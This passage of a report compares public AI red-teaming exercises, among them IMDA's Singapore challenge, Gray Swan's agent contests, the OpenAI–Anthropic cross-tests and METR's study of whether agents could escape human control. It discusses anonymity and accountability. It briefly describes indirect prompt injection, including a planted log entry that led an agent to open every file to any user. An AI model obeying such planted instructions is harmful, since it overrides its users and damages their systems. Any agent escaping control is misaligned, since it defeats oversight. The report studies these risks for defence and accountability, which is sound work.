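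IMDA gave the models codenames during testing so that the players' opinions of the companies wouldn't affect their work. It also told players to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking techniques. For example, a player might ask how to raise a worry about a colleague's pregnancy with the boss, and flag the answer if it showed bias. Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses flagged at the in-person event, and 86.1% of those accepted needed only one prompt.

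Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted examples, which suggests that safeguards work less well outside English. IMDA calls this only indicative, because the players' own language skills also affected the result. It also warns that the players used different prompts on different models, so the exercise didn't compare the models on equal terms.

The scoring favoured short attacks, with three points for success in one prompt and one point for success in three. IMDA chose this scoring so that it could later turn the results into a benchmark. Grading was the hardest part of the project, as Howard had suggested it would be. Annotators disagreed about borderline cases and sometimes wanted a label between "harmful" and "not harmful".

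The next edition moved away from comparing developers' models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in applications built on AI.

### A public ranking, with seven names missing

Gray Swan, an AI security company, went further towards naming developers. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, it ran a competition on its website in which people attacked AI agents for cash prizes. UK AISI was the main sponsor and reviewed players' appeals, and the US AI Safety Institute helped judge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers contributed to the $171,800 in prize money.

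The players attacked 22 models under codenames and tried to produce 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour. In some tasks they planted instructions in material the agent would read, which is called indirect prompt injection. One planted entry in a log file led an agent to let any user read, change and run every file on the system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts.

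After the contest, Gray Swan (2025) published the models' names and the share of attempts that broke each one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 1.47% in its "thinking" mode, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did worst, at 6.49%. With so many attempts, even these low percentages mean many failures, and players broke every model on every behaviour.

Seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request. They finished between ninth and eighteenth, with rates from 2.99% to 4.64%. Their developers may have wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison or to hide unannounced products. Google DeepMind helped pay for the prizes, but none of the 15 models Gray Swan named is Google's. One or more of the anonymous seven could be, though Gray Swan doesn't say.

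The three models at the bottom of the ranking came from Meta and Mistral, and all have downloadable weights. The testers may not have needed the developers' agreement, or even contacted them, so the developers may have had less chance to ask for anonymity. If so, the ranking disadvantaged companies that released their weights, because companies with closed models could negotiate over being named.

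Gray Swan gave the sponsoring developers the full set of attacks so that they could test their next models against it, which is a more practical benefit than an early look at a report. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because Gray Swan ranks the companies that help fund its contests and sells security services to AI developers. UK AISI's role in appeals provides some protection against that.

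*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports on a later competition with 464 participants and 13 models from nine developers, including three Chinese companies. The organisers switched off most of the models' extended reasoning to make the comparison fairer. They counted 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts, after removing duplicates. Government testers stayed involved. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the American centre CAISI describes a paper it published with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers.

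By August 2026, Gray Swan had run its contest on indirect prompt injection six times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, which developed Beam, includes the contest in its account of prompt-injection testing and is co-sponsoring a larger bounty with other developers. This is better evidence of use than DEF CON 31 produced, but it doesn't show that any particular attack led Reflection to change Beam.

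### Two studies without a crowd

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in August 2025. With only two companies, anonymity would have been pointless, and they didn't need an outside organiser. Each had a reason to test fairly, because the other was testing its models at the same time. But companies that can retaliate may also go easy on each other, and customers have no neutral assessment to consult.

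METR's study of early 2026 examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control, and it went much deeper than the public contests. It was a risk assessment for which METR had access to internal models and company information, so it is only partly comparable with a red-teaming event.

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says the study found agents doing significant engineering work at AI companies. It also argues that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than examining one model at release. A developer that agrees to company-wide assessment can't choose a convenient model for the test.

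### Which terms recur

The table uses a dash where the public accounts leave something open.

| Exercise | Convener | Developers | Access | Anonymity | Publication | Result or known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, with White House support | 8 | Models of differing kinds, through Scale AI | Identities hidden from players and missing from the data | Report and data in 2024 | No unknown flaws; findings hard for developers to use |
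| DEF CON 32, 2024 | AI Village | 1 | One open model | None | Raw data | Novel failures and faulty evaluations |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | Humane Intelligence and a US government partner | 4 | Office software | – | Official report reportedly withheld | 139 new attacks, reportedly |
| Singapore, 2024 | IMDA and Humane Intelligence | 4 | Three open models and one closed model | Codenames during testing | Report in 2025 | Data for a planned benchmark |
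| Gray Swan agent contest, 2025 | Gray Swan and UK AISI | At least 6 | 22 models acting as agents | Codenames, then names for 15 models | Ranking and paper | Attack data for sponsoring developers |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The two companies | 2 | Each other's models | None | Results from both companies | – |
| Gray Swan injection contest, published 2026 | Gray Swan, with UK AISI and developers as sponsors | 9 | 13 models acting as agents | Developers named in the paper | Paper | Reflection includes the recurring contest in its report on Beam |
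| METR study, 2026 | METR | 4 | Internal models and company information | Companies named | Public report, after companies approved non-public details | Private reports for the companies |

Nearly all of these exercises limited the subject of the test in advance. DEF CON 31 set 21 challenges, Singapore tested for bias, and METR looked at loss of control. With such a limit, an internal sponsor can tell the company's lawyers what outsiders will be doing. Government support was also common, although OpenAI and Anthropic ran their exercise without it, and the CAMLIS report went unpublished despite it.

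Three exercises that attracted several developers used codenames, but these can't have been essential for every developer. Anthropic joined DEF CON 31 with its identity hidden, and two years later it helped sponsor a contest that published its scores. Anthropic came top in that contest, and a company that expects to do well has less need of a codename. Besides sparing developers embarrassment, the codenames in Singapore and at Gray Swan were also meant to stop testers from treating a famous model differently.

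Findings seem to have been most useful where the organisers planned for their use from the start. IMDA rewarded short attacks because it wanted a benchmark. Gray Swan gave sponsors attacks to try on their next models, and reran its contest as those models changed. Cash prizes and a month of access probably also helped. DEF CON visitors, by contrast, had less than an hour each and almost no chance of winning anything.

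Eight cases can't prove which term was decisive, because the organisers changed several terms at once and developers had become more used to outside testing by 2025. There are also very few documented refusals to compare with the acceptances, and organisers whose approach fails early are unlikely to publish a report about it. Cattell doesn't name the companies that lost interest in the winter of 2022–23, and OpenAI and Google may have missed Singapore for reasons unrelated to the terms.

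### Anonymity and accountability

Developers, testers and the public need different amounts of information about whose model failed. A developer needs its own results, with enough detail to repeat the attack. Testers don't need to know whose model they are attacking, and may be fairer if they don't. The public needs names to hold a company responsible. The organizers of DEF CON 31 hid the developers' names from players during the contest and also left them out of the published data. Leaving them out was a safe way to keep a promise to eight nervous companies, but names can be hidden during a contest and published afterward.

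Gray Swan's approach of revealing names afterwards is better for accountability, as long as companies can't opt out too easily. Gray Swan let developers wait until after the contest to decide whether to be named, when they probably had some idea of their results. A fairer rule would make each company choose before testing begins. Some would then insist on permanent anonymity, and organisers would have to decide whether having them take part was worth leaving them unnamed.

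Permanent anonymity may be worth accepting for a first exercise if no companies would take part without it. It's harder to justify for a company that has already taken part several times, or for a product that millions of people use. If organisers do grant it, they can still publish how many companies asked to stay anonymous and the range of their scores. Gray Swan's table includes this information, so readers can tell that the seven unnamed models are in the middle of the ranking.
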